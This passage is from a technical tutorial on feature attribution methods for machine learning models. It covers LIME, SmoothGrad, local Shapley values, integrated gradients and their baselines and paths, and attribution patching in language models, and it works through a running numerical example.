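Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its string of ones and zeros, and D is a distance. The kernel width w determines how quickly the weights fall off. Ω is a penalty on complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to infinity if g uses more than K features and to zero otherwise. Because finding the exact minimum is impractical with that penalty, they select K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then set the coefficients by weighted least squares. They used K = 10 for their image explanations.

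The default kernel width depends on the type of data. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) gives it as 0.25 for images. For tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the kernel as exp(−D²/(2ν²)) and the default ν as √(0.75d), where d is the number of columns. In the software, D² is the number of columns in which a copy falls into a different range from the original. Even a copy that differs in every column therefore gets a weight of exp(−d/(1.5d)), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for the original. This is the lowest possible weight, so tabular LIME is hardly local at its default width.

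The on-off version is easy to work out for the running example. If a switched-off feature takes the value 0, there are four possible copies:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1.1 |
| on | off | 1.0 |
| off | on | 0.1 |
| off | off | 0 |

The linear function 1.0 z1′ + 0.1 z2′ fits all four exactly, so the weights make no difference, and LIME gives x1 a score of 1.0 and x2 a score of 0.1. These scores are contributions relative to (0, 0), not slopes. Something similar seems to hold for images. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients scores summed over each superpixel.

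### When LIME and SmoothGrad coincide

SmoothGrad gives x1 a score of 0.02 or 0.16, and LIME gives it 1.0, mainly because the two methods use different copies. If LIME used the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad, the difference would disappear. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analyse C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input, gives every copy the same weight, and fits a linear function by ordinary least squares without a penalty. They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same scores as the number of copies grows.

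The proof has two parts. When the noise is independent across features, the least-squares coefficient for feature i is the covariance between the output and that feature, divided by the variance of the noise:

coefficient i = E[f(x + ε) εi] / σ².

The slope of the blurred model is the same expression. The value f_σ(x) is an average of f under a Gaussian curve centred on x. Moving x moves the curve, and at a distance εi from the centre, the curve's height changes at a rate of εi/σ² times the height. The slope of the average is therefore E[f(x + ε) εi]/σ², a case of Stein's lemma, which is a standard result about Gaussian variables. SmoothGrad also converges to the slope of f_σ, so the two methods agree.

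In the running example with σ = 1, the covariance between the output and x1 is 0.159 and the variance of the noise is 1, so the coefficient is 0.16. With σ = 0.5, the covariance is 0.0057 and the variance is 0.25, which gives 0.02. For x2, the covariance is 0.1σ², so the coefficient is always 0.1. These coefficients equal SmoothGrad's scores, although the calculation used no gradients.

Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, but it fails for functions with jumps. A decision tree's output is constant between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and SmoothGrad scores every feature zero. C-LIME does detect the jumps. For a step from 0 to 1 exactly at the input, noise with σ = 1 gives a coefficient of about 0.4, which is still the slope of the blurred tree. SmoothGrad's score is therefore the incorrect one.

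The methods also differ in how many copies they need. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME. This makes sense because SmoothGrad gets a slope for every feature from each copy, while C-LIME gets only a single output. In their experiments on small neural networks with 2 to 15 features, about 100 copies were enough for the two methods to agree closely. But a least-squares fit on individual pixels, with 150,528 coefficients, has no unique solution unless there are more copies than coefficients. Grouping the pixels into superpixels avoids this problem.

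Restoring LIME's weights while keeping the Gaussian copies has the same effect as lowering the noise, because a Gaussian bell curve multiplied by a Gaussian kernel with the same centre is a narrower bell curve. Its standard deviation s is given by 1/s² = 1/σ² + 2/w². If σ is 1 and the kernel width w is 0.82, then s is 0.5. In the running example, the score for x1 then drops from 0.16 to 0.02, which puts it behind x2.

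### Ranges and kernel widths in tables

People rarely run LIME in this simplified form. For tables, the standard software divides each column into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data. To make a copy, it picks one of these ranges at random for each column and draws a value from it. The linear function receives only a one or a zero for each column, where one means the copy's value is in the same range as the original's.

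Garreau and von Luxburg derive formulas for the coefficients that this procedure produces when the number of copies is large. The formulas show that any two inputs in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. A small change that moves an input from one range to the next can produce a very different explanation.

When each feature acts separately, as in the running example, the coefficient is the feature's average effect within the range containing the input's value minus its average effect in the other ranges. Suppose the training data are spread evenly, with x1 between −1 and 7 and x2 between 0 and 8. The ranges for x2 are then 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8, and the input's value, x2 = 1, falls in the lowest. The term 0.1 x2 averages 0.1 in that range and 0.5 across the other three, so x2 gets a score of −0.4. This score correctly reflects that a value between 0 and 2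 is low compared with the alternatives, but a reader who takes it for a slope will think that raising x2 lowers the output, when it always raises it.

| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, σ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, σ = 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| On-off LIME, missing features set to 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Tabular LIME, four ranges | 0.33 | −0.4 |

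The number of ranges also matters. If an input lies in the middle of five ranges, that range's average can equal the average of the other four, and the coefficient is then zero however strongly the model depends on the feature. Garreau and von Luxburg show this with a linear model of ten features and evenly spread data. With four ranges the coefficients were clearly different from zero, but with five nearly all vanished.

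Kernel width can also make a feature disappear from the explanation. In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg used a simplified LIME that weighted copies by their actual distance from the input. They explained the function 10x1 − 10x2 in a space of ten features. With a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished while the first did not. Their follow-up paper shows that the width has no effect on the explanation of a linear model with the default weights, which depend on how many features fall in a different range from the input's.

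The kernel width still matters for nonlinear models. Garreau and von Luxburg applied tabular LIME with the default weights to a nonlinear regression model trained on wine data, and at least one coefficient changed from negative to positive as they varied the width. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue more generally in *Regional Explanations* that LIME is unreliable at detecting the features that matter locally. When they trained a random forest on data about 1,000 German credit applicants and then halved LIME's kernel width, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. An applicant could therefore be told that the same fact counted either for or against them, depending on a kernel width that neither they nor the bank had a principled way to choose.

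Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, because coefficients shrink towards zero at small widths and behave erratically at intermediate widths. This is sensible if the aim is a stable answer, but at large widths every copy counts about equally, so the coefficient only compares the feature's current range with all its other ranges, averaged over the whole table. The explanation then loses the locality that was the reason for using LIME.

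Under the remaining weights, a copy can count as near even if it lies at the far end of one column, as long as it shares the input's ranges in the other columns. Garreau and von Luxburg built a model that was flat everywhere except for one bump, and used LIME to explain inputs far from the bump. If an input shared a range with the bump in one column, LIME gave that column a large positive score, even though the model was flat around the input. They expect such alignments to be less common in tables with many columns.

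### Different runs, different explanations

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can disagree. Tan and colleagues tested LIME on an image classifier, running it twice on one image with different random seeds and 16,384 copies each time. The Jaccard index between the two explanations, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common, was below 0.4. Ribeiro and colleagues, however, had expected the weighting to make the method "fairly robust to sampling noise".

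They trace the instability to the weights. Suppose an image has 20 superpixels, and distance depends on how many a copy lacks. With the default width of 0.25, a copy that lacks ten superpixels gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a copy that lacks only one gets about 10⁻⁷. Most random copies lack around ten. The chance of drawing one that lacks at most one superpixel is about 2 in 100,000, so a set of 16,384 copies will usually contain none. The software adds a mild penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, and this penalty dominates the fit when the weights are so small.

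Tan and colleagues propose dropping the weights and instead drawing more of the copies that would have had high weights. Each superpixel stays in the picture with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/w²)), where w is the width. This converges to the same answer as LIME with far fewer copies. At a width of 0.25, however, a given superpixel drops out only about once in nine million draws, so nearly every copy would be the untouched image. This suggests that the width is far too small for this way of measuring distance, which no sampling scheme can fix.

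The weights also depend on the choice of distance. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors of ones and zeros. With that distance and the same width, a copy missing half the input's features would get a weight of about 0.25 instead of 10⁻⁷⁰, so tiny weights can't be causing every unstable LIME explanation.

Users can detect sampling noise by running LIME several times, and reduce it by increasing the number of copies until the scores settle. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the scores do settle for tabular data. But rerunning LIME at the same settings won't show whether a different width or number of ranges would have given a different answer.

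### Superpixels and what replaces them

For images, the user must also choose what replaces a missing superpixel, which is another form of the baseline problem from the first section. In the running example, on-off LIME gives x1 a score of 1.0 if a missing x1 is set to 0, but a score of 0 if it is set to 1, because the function is flat between 1 and 2.

Replacing whole patches also produces copies that are far from the original. On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues measured a typical distance of about 0.7 times the distance between the photograph and a black image. For the image they examined most closely, the linear function explained almost none of the variation in the model's output near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested measuring how well the linear function fits the altered copies and showing users the result with the scores. A poor fit is a useful warning, but the function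 may fit the patched images well and still be a poor description of how the model responds to smaller changes.

LIME cannot show detail finer than its superpixels. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on a dog's ear. If the ear has its own superpixel, LIME can single it out, but if the segmentation algorithm merges the ear with part of the wall behind it, LIME highlights that part of the wall too. The algorithm usually segments the image by colour and texture, without information about which features the classifier uses. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) covers many variants of LIME, including DSEG-LIME, which replaces the usual segmentation with a hierarchical one derived from data.

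If a classifier uses a property of the whole picture, LIME can't explain it with any segmentation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a label that the presence or absence of patches can't explain. Text has more natural units, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees on text.

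### Credit for features that are switched off

Most of the failures described so far come from settings that a careful user might change. Amoukou and Brunel raise a more basic objection, which also applies to local Shapley values. Like the Shapley–Shubik scores in the first section, local Shapley values average over every order of the features, but each feature's value is drawn at random from the data until its turn comes.

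Their simplest example has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model outputs X1 + X2 if X6 is zero or negative, and X3 + X4 if X6 is positive. For an input with a negative X6, changing X3 alone never affects the output, so one might expect X3 to get a score of zero.

The local Shapley value of X3 is not zero. In half of the orders, X6 is fixed at its actual value before X3 is, and fixing X3 then makes no difference. In the other half, X6 is still random when X3 is fixed. The model then has a 50% chance of using X3, so fixing X3 changes the expected output by half its value. Averaging the two cases gives X3 a score of 0.25 times its value, and the same reasoning gives X1 a score of 0.75 times its value. Completeness holds only because the score for X6 contains a term that cancels the credit for X3. Amoukou and Brunel prove that the problem can arise for any function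 that is linear within each of a set of boxes, even if the features are independent and the computation is exact.

For LIME, their evidence is experimental. They left out X6, ranked the other features by the size of their scores, and checked how many of the top two were the ones the model was using for that input. LIME got 53% right over 50 runs, compared with the 50% expected from picking two of the first four features at random.

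LIME's poor performance here follows from Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas. At the default width for six columns, a copy with X6 in a different range keeps about 90% of its weight, even if the model uses the other two features for that copy. LIME therefore gives X1 about 51% of the coefficient it would have if the model always used it, and X3 about 49%. Because this difference is so small, the ranking depends mostly on which features happen to have extreme values. A much smaller width would favour the active features but would also cause the instability described above.

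Amoukou and Brunel report that local Shapley values got only 41% right in the experiment, which is harder to understand. Ranking the features by the exact scores (0.75 times the value for X1 and X2, and 0.25 times the value for X3 and X4) should fill about 80% of the top two places correctly. The calculation above is therefore better evidence against Shapley values than the reported hit rate, and it points to a milder fault.

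"Irrelevant" here means only that X3 doesn't affect the prediction for this input. The model does use X3 for other inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that tabular LIME gives a score of zero, apart from sampling noise, to a feature that the model never uses. Someone who wants to know how this prediction differs from a typical one could defend giving X3 some credit, since X3 would have mattered if X6 had been positive. But if a bank told an applicant that X3 had contributed to their rejection, the applicant would reasonably but wrongly conclude that a different X3 might have changed the outcome.

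Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, sorts inputs into groups for which the same features matter, then scores each feature by how much the prediction error in the group rises when a model can't use it. R-LOCO got 97% right in the six-feature example, but only 67% for a more complicated model with interactions between features. Its accuracy depends on finding groups that match the model's pieces, and all inputs in a group receive the same scores.

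## Integrated gradients: summing slopes along a path from a baseline

SmoothGrad and LIME sample points around the input. Integrated gradients samples points on the straight line between a baseline x′ and the input x, and accumulates the slopes along it. Feature i gets the score

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

α is the fraction of the line covered, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is therefore the average slope for feature i along the line. Multiplying this average by the feature's change from baseline to input converts it into a change in the output.

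In the running example, the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α), with α going from 0 to 1. The slope for x1 is 1 on the first half of the line, where x1 is below 1, and 0 on the second half. Its average slope is 0.5 and x1 changes by 2, so its score is 1.0. The slope for x2 is 0.1 throughout and x2 changes by 1, so its score is 0.1. The two scores add up to the output of 1.1. Integrated gradients avoids the saturation problem because the average includes the part of the line where x1 still had an effect, whereas a saliency map uses only the slope at the end of the line.

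### Computing the scores

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a large network, so Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps m.
2. Construct the m points x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m.
3. Compute the gradient of the chosen logit at each point.
4. Average the m gradients and multiply each entry by xi − x′i.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′). If the two differ noticeably, increase m and start again.

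With five steps in the running example, x1 takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Its slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so its score is 0.8 and the total is 0.9, well short of 1.1. With 25 steps x1's score is 0.96, and with 125 it is 0.992.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. The check in step 5 takes little compute and is worth doing, but it can miss errors because a score that is too high for one pixel can offset a score that is too low for another. Doubling m and comparing the individual scores is a stricter test.

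### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which attribution method was best, because a strange map might come from the model, the altered test images or the method. So they listed properties that any method should have and looked for one that had them.

Integrated gradients satisfies **completeness** because of the chain rule. As α increases, the output changes at a rate of Σ (xi − x′i) ∂f/∂xi, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output. Integrating each term of the sum separately gives one feature's score, so the scores add up to the total change.

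**Sensitivity** requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Input gradients violate this when the feature is saturated. Any complete method satisfies sensitivity, since the one feature that changed must receive the whole difference in output.

**Implementation invariance** requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Gradients have this property, because a function's slopes don't depend on how someone wired the network. DeepLIFT does not have it. Consider these two networks:

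- max(0, max(0, x1) − max(0, x2) − 1)
- max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second, because it calculates a separate ratio of changes at each unit, and such ratios don't obey the chain rule.

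Every path from the baseline to the input defines a different method that satisfies all three axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles in the function and have equal values. Averaging over several paths can also preserve this symmetry, as the Shapley–Shubik method does. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the same formula from other sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey take this as support for integrated gradients, but point out that every such proof first restricts the kinds of method it considers. The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use, and combining completeness with linearity has a drawback, which the next section explains.

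Integrated gradients has helped researchers find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, and noticed that several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They also found that, in a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they seek, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

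### Choosing the baseline

The factor xi − x′i gives a score of zero to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, however steep its slopes. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always score zero, as they do with gradient times input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark in the map. In a worse case from medicine, a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, so the map gives blood sugar no importance, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

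The running example shows how much depends on the choice. As in the previous section, suppose the training data are spread evenly over x1 from −1 to 7 and x2 from 0 to 8.

| Baseline | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (3, 4), the average input | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Every training input, scores averaged | 0.25 | −0.3 | −0.05 |

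All four rows satisfy completeness, but they compare the output with different references. The first row uses the output at zero, and the last uses the average output over the data. The score for x2 changes sign because its value, 1, is above zero but below a typical value.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, so that the scores account for the whole output. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. An adversarial example could have an output near zero for the class "elephant", but if it were used as the baseline, the scores would partly reflect the pattern hidden in it. Deciding whether a baseline is free of signal requires judgement about the application and can't be done from the model alone. For text they use an embedding of all zeros (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network).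 No word has that embedding, but they observe that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternative baselines for images. The valid image farthest from the original avoids blind spots, but it contains so much information about the original that it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy gives low scores to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, which leaves scattered gaps in the map. Averaging over many baselines removes the gaps, and when the baselines are training examples, the method is called expected gradients (last row of the table). Expected gradients needs more samples to converge, and it can give a black pixel a nonzero score because most baselines are not black there.

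They did not find a best baseline. Their test removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured the drop in the logit, and the blurred baseline did especially well when pixels were removed by blurring them. Such a test also needs a stand-in for missing pixels, so a method can score well partly because it uses the same one.

Drawing baselines from a Gaussian centred on the input, as they suggest, can give different scores from SmoothGrad, though they describe the results as quite similar. The averaged scores reflect how the function bends around the input rather than how steep it is. By completeness, they add up to f(x) minus the output of the blurred model. For a linear model that difference is zero, and so is every individual score, because the positive and negative noise cancels. In the running example with σ = 1, x1 gets about 0.08 and x2 gets 0, whereas SmoothGrad gives them 0.16 and 0.1.

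### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether a change that makes no difference to the model can alter the explanation. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They subtracted 1 from every pixel, making black −1 and white 0, and created a second network by adjusting the first-layer biases to compensate. A first-layer unit computes w·x + b before its ReLU. If the input becomes x + m, replacing b with b − w·m leaves the result unchanged. The second network therefore has the same weights, outputs and gradients as the first for every digit.

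Saliency maps were identical for the two networks, since they depend only on the gradients. Gradient times input changed because the pixel values had changed. Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was all zeros for both networks, but not when it was a black image for both. In the second network, all zeros is a white image, so the white strokes of the digit score zero and the attribution goes to the background.

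A black baseline passes this test only because the shift was the same for every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues then added a faint drawing of a cat to every image, again cancelling it in the first layer. They designed the drawing by working backwards from the map they wanted. If a feature has slope g and value x, and the desired score under gradient times input is s, the shift has to be s/g − x. In the running example, x2 has a slope of 0.1 and a value of 1. Recording it as 70 and subtracting 69 inside the network raises its score from 0.1 to 7. On MNIST, the cat appeared in the maps for gradient times input and for integrated gradients with either baseline.

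This objection to integrated gradients is weaker than it first appears. If the user shifts the baseline along with the data, xi − x′i and the slopes along the line don't change, so the scores don't either. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property, which also covers stretching the data, as affine scale invariance. After the cat has been added, the equivalent of a black image is a black image with a cat on it, so a uniformly black baseline is a different reference point. The experiment shows that the baselines "zero" and "the lowest value" have no fixed meaning.

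This still matters in practice because many programmers standardise tables before training, which moves the average of each column to zero. Two banks could have models that agree on every applicant, one using raw data and the other standardised data. If both used an all-zeros baseline, then in the running example the first bank would get scores of 1.0 and 0.1, and the second would get 0 and −0.3. A reader would notice a cat in a picture of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a comparable distortion in audio or text might go unnoticed.

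### What lies along the line

The path from a black baseline to a photograph consists of copies of the photograph whose brightness is scaled by α, from 0 to 1. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted an image classifier's output along such paths and found that it rose quickly at small α and then levelled off. The large gradients were also at small α. Much of the map therefore reflects how the output changes between a black image and a very dark photograph, and very dark photographs are rare in the training data.

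Parts of the path where the output is nearly flat can also add to the scores. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) examines a photograph for which the output hardly changed once α passed 0.3. The gradients remained large all the way to the input, but pointed almost at right angles to the path. Suppose two pixels brighten at the same rate and have slopes of 50 and −50. Their effects on the output cancel, but one accumulates a large positive score and the other an equally large negative score.

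Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the line were correlated, so irrelevant pixels kept nonzero scores. If the gradients had varied randomly, these scores would mostly have averaged out. Completeness constrains only the sum of all the scores, so it doesn't rule out the unwanted ones, which cancel in the total.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows the effect in two dimensions, using a small network trained to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. The network's output was nearly flat except at the boundary between the clouds. Points in the same flat region have almost the same output, so each point's two scores add up to almost the same total. But where the line from the baseline to a point ran along the steep boundary for much of its length, one coordinate got a large positive score and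 the other a large negative score.

Their conclusion that each coordinate should have the same score at every point of a crescent doesn't follow. A point directly above the baseline differs from it only in height, so its horizontal coordinate should get little if any credit. The large cancelling scores are a better reason for concern, because they arise from slopes that a slightly different path would have missed.

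### Adapted paths

Guided integrated gradients is designed to avoid steep regions. At each step it finds the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values, picks the 10% with the smallest slopes, and moves only those towards the photograph. The scores remain complete because completeness holds for any path.

Kapishnikov and colleagues scored the maps by how well they picked out objects that people had outlined, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On ImageNet with one standard network, the guided path scored 0.712, the straight path 0.655, and a simple edge detector 0.610. On retina scans, the straight path scored 0.833, the edge detector 0.643, and the guided path 0.619. Forcing the guided path back to the straight line at 20 points raised its score to 0.863, so an unconstrained path can evidently make the map worse. The outlines show only where the object is, so these scores don't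 measure whether a map found the pixels the network used.

Later results are less favourable to the guided path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared methods on six image models by removing or restoring pixels in order of their scores. The straight line beat the guided path for all six models on two of the three measures. On the third, which tracks the model's confidence as pixels are restored, highest-scoring first, the guided path won for two models.

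An adapted path also depends on the model, which creates a new kind of instability. Suppose the guided path for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) moves one feature at a time. If the baseline is (0, 0.001), x2 has a slope of zero and moves first, so x1 gets the full score of 1. If the baseline is (0.001, 0), x1 moves first and x2 gets the full score. The straight line gives nearly everything to x1 in both cases.

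Salek and Enguehard use geodesics, which are shortest paths with distance measured by how much the output changes. For a single output, all paths along which the output never falls are equally short. In the same example, these include the path that moves x1 first and the path that moves x2 first. The two give opposite scores, so something other than the model has to determine which path to use.

They also propose a stricter version of completeness, in which the absolute values of the scores must add up to the absolute change in output. They state that geodesics always satisfy it, but that can't be true in general. For the function x1 − x2 at (3, 2) with baseline (0, 0), every path gives scores of 3 and −2. Their absolute values add up to 5, but the output changes by 1. These scores are correct, since increasing x2 lowers the output.

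Other proposals choose the path by different criteria. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image, and paths that stay close to the data manifold by moving through the internal representation of an image generator. It also describes IG², which follows steep gradients to avoid flat regions, the opposite of what guided integrated gradients does. *FRInGe* (2026) describes another method that moves the points on the line uphill. Researchers disagree about whether the steep parts of the function are noise or the evidence they are looking for.

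Myana and colleagues keep the straight line but divide each step's change in output among the features in proportion to exp(gi²/τ), where gi is the slope for feature i and τ is a constant, 3 in most of their experiments. Large values of τ make the shares more equal, so fluctuations in the slopes matter less. The scores on images were far more stable. But a feature with a slope of zero still gets a share, even if the model never uses it. In the running example with τ = 3, x1 gets 0.64 and x2 gets 0.46, although x2 contributes only 0.1. The right τ depends on the scale of the slopes, so these figures don't carry over to images, but they show that making the scores more stable in this way can give a feature too much credit.

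### Language models

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into an embedding. The usual baseline sets all the embeddings to zero, so the line from the baseline to the prompt runs through scaled-down copies of the prompt's embeddings, which don't correspond to any text.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined the gradients along this line in LLaMA-3.2, a small open model, for a prompt in which the word "Columbia" drives the prediction "liberal". The plain gradient singled out "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave most of the credit to the first few tokens because the points near the zero baseline dominated the sum. At α of about 0.01, the gradients were very large and concentrated at the start of the prompt, where many language models direct a lot of attention whatever the words are (an "attention sink"). Further along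 the line, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

Normalisation layers may explain part of this. Such a layer rescales its input to a standard length, so shrinking an embedding to a hundredth of its size barely changes the layer's output but makes it a hundred times as sensitive to sideways changes, which again produces large slopes at right angles to the line. With a single normalisation layer, adding up the scores of a token's embedding entries cancels these slopes' contributions exactly. Liu and colleagues instead take the length of each token's list of scores. This discards the signs, so the contributions don't cancel, and the scores no longer satisfy completeness. Summing the scores might therefore have produced a less distorted result.

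When Liu and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring tokens, integrated gradients did much worse than gradient times input on some models, about as well on others, and better than every other method on one translation task. They used 20 steps, starting at α = 0.05. Sundararajan and colleagues needed at least 100 steps for translation, so numerical error may also have contributed to the poor results.

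Another remedy is to train the model on the baseline. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B by replacing a random fraction of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with a special mask token and having the model recover the originals. The model thus learns what to predict when a position carries no information. Its training covers prompts made up entirely of masks, but not a list of zeros.

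The mask embedding is the most principled baseline in this literature, because training defines what "missing" means, not the person writing the explanation. However, the points between the baseline and the input are still unfamiliar to the model. For example, an embedding halfway between the mask and "Columbia" never occurs in training. Revealing whole tokens one at a time would avoid these points, but it requires choosing an order or averaging over many. Most language models can't use this baseline, because they learn to predict the next token and have no mask.

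### The same estimate for hidden activations

To find which components of a network produced an output, researchers can use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, copy a component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how much the output changes. The measurement is exact for that swap, but each component requires another run, and a large model has many components.

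Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. If a is a component's activation on the first prompt and a′ its activation on the second, the estimated effect of the swap is

(a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a,

with the slopes taken at the first prompt. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the slopes for every component. This is gradient times input again, except that the second prompt provides the baseline. A baseline from a real prompt is an improvement on zero, since the model produced that activation itself, though the answer then applies only to the chosen pair of prompts.

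The estimate also has the saturation problem. Suppose x1 in the running example is a hidden activation with the value 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. The slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect of replacing 2 with 0 is 0, but the actual effect is −1.0. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect of the reverse swap is +2, twice the actual effect of +1.0. This often happens in attention. When a head (one of the units that move information between tokens) puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes hardly affect it, although a large change could redirect it completely. AtP*, a refinement of attribution patching, handles this case by recomputing the attention weights exactly instead of relying on their slope.

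Averaging the slope along the line from 2 to 0 gives 0.5, and multiplying by the change of −2 gives the correct −1.0. Doing this separately for every component would take at least as many runs as activation patching. A method called EAP-IG therefore moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in a few steps, averages each component's slopes over those steps, and multiplies the average by the component's total change.

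This shortcut is no longer exactly integrated gradients for the component, because a hidden activation rarely changes at a steady rate when the input does. For example, if the activation is h = z² and the output is h², then moving the input z from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, all of it through h. The slope with respect to h is 2h, or 2z², which averages 2/3 over evenly spaced values of z. The shortcut therefore attributes only 0.67 of the change to h. That is still much closer to 1 than the estimates from a single slope, which are 0 at z = 0 and 2 at z = 1.

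## What a local approximation says about the model elsewhere

A gradient describes only the effect of vanishingly small changes to the input, but people who use attribution scores usually want to know about larger ones, such as a $5,000 raise or the removal of a watermark from an X-ray. Whether the scores can be used to predict the effects of these larger changes depends on how the model behaves farther from the original input.

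A function of one feature can be flat within 0.01 of the input and have a slope of 1,000 beyond that. Its gradient at the input is zero, but at a distance of 0.1 the output has risen by 1,000 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 90. A network needs only two ReLUs to compute this function. Raising the slope to a million would increase the change to 90,000 without altering the gradient at the input.

A gradient can be zero right next to a huge change, but it can also be huge where almost nothing changes, as with the ripple in the section on input gradients. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) notes that adding such a wave, ε sin(mx), to a model's loss can change the slope by as much as mε, which grows without limit as m increases.

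### Limits on steepness and bending

A Lipschitz constant L rules out the worst of this. It guarantees that the outputs at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖.

Within a distance r of the input, the output can then change by at most L × r. The flat-then-steep function has L = 1,000, so the bound at a distance of 0.1 is 100, close to the actual change of 90. In the running example, the steepest gradient is (1, 0.1), which has a length of about 1.005, so lowering x1 from 2 to 0 can change the output by at most 2.01. The actual change is 1.0.

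This bound doesn't depend on the gradient at the input, so it is the same whatever the saliency map looks like. The gradient is useful at a distance only if it also changes slowly. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error of the linear approximation at distance r is at most βr²/2. For example, if the gradient at the input is zero and β = 2, the output can't change by more than 0.01 within a distance of 0.1.

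Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this into a general test of explanations. They start with a class of functions that the model might be, and keep only those that give the observed output at the input. They call an explanation informative if learning it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the remaining set, which is a measure of how well the functions in the set can fit random labels.

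| What one knows about the model | Is the gradient informative? |
|---|---|
| Linear, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Within ε of a linear function | No |
| Differentiable, with bounded outputs | No |
| Differentiable, with a limit on steepness | No |
| Differentiable, with limits on steepness and on how fast the gradient changes | Yes |

The negative results share one argument. Any function that fits a given set of labels can be bent inside a tiny region around the input until its gradient there matches the explanation. The function still fits all the labels, so learning the gradient rules out nothing important. The second row is the most instructive because such a model is almost linear overall, yet a ripple can still make its gradient arbitrary.

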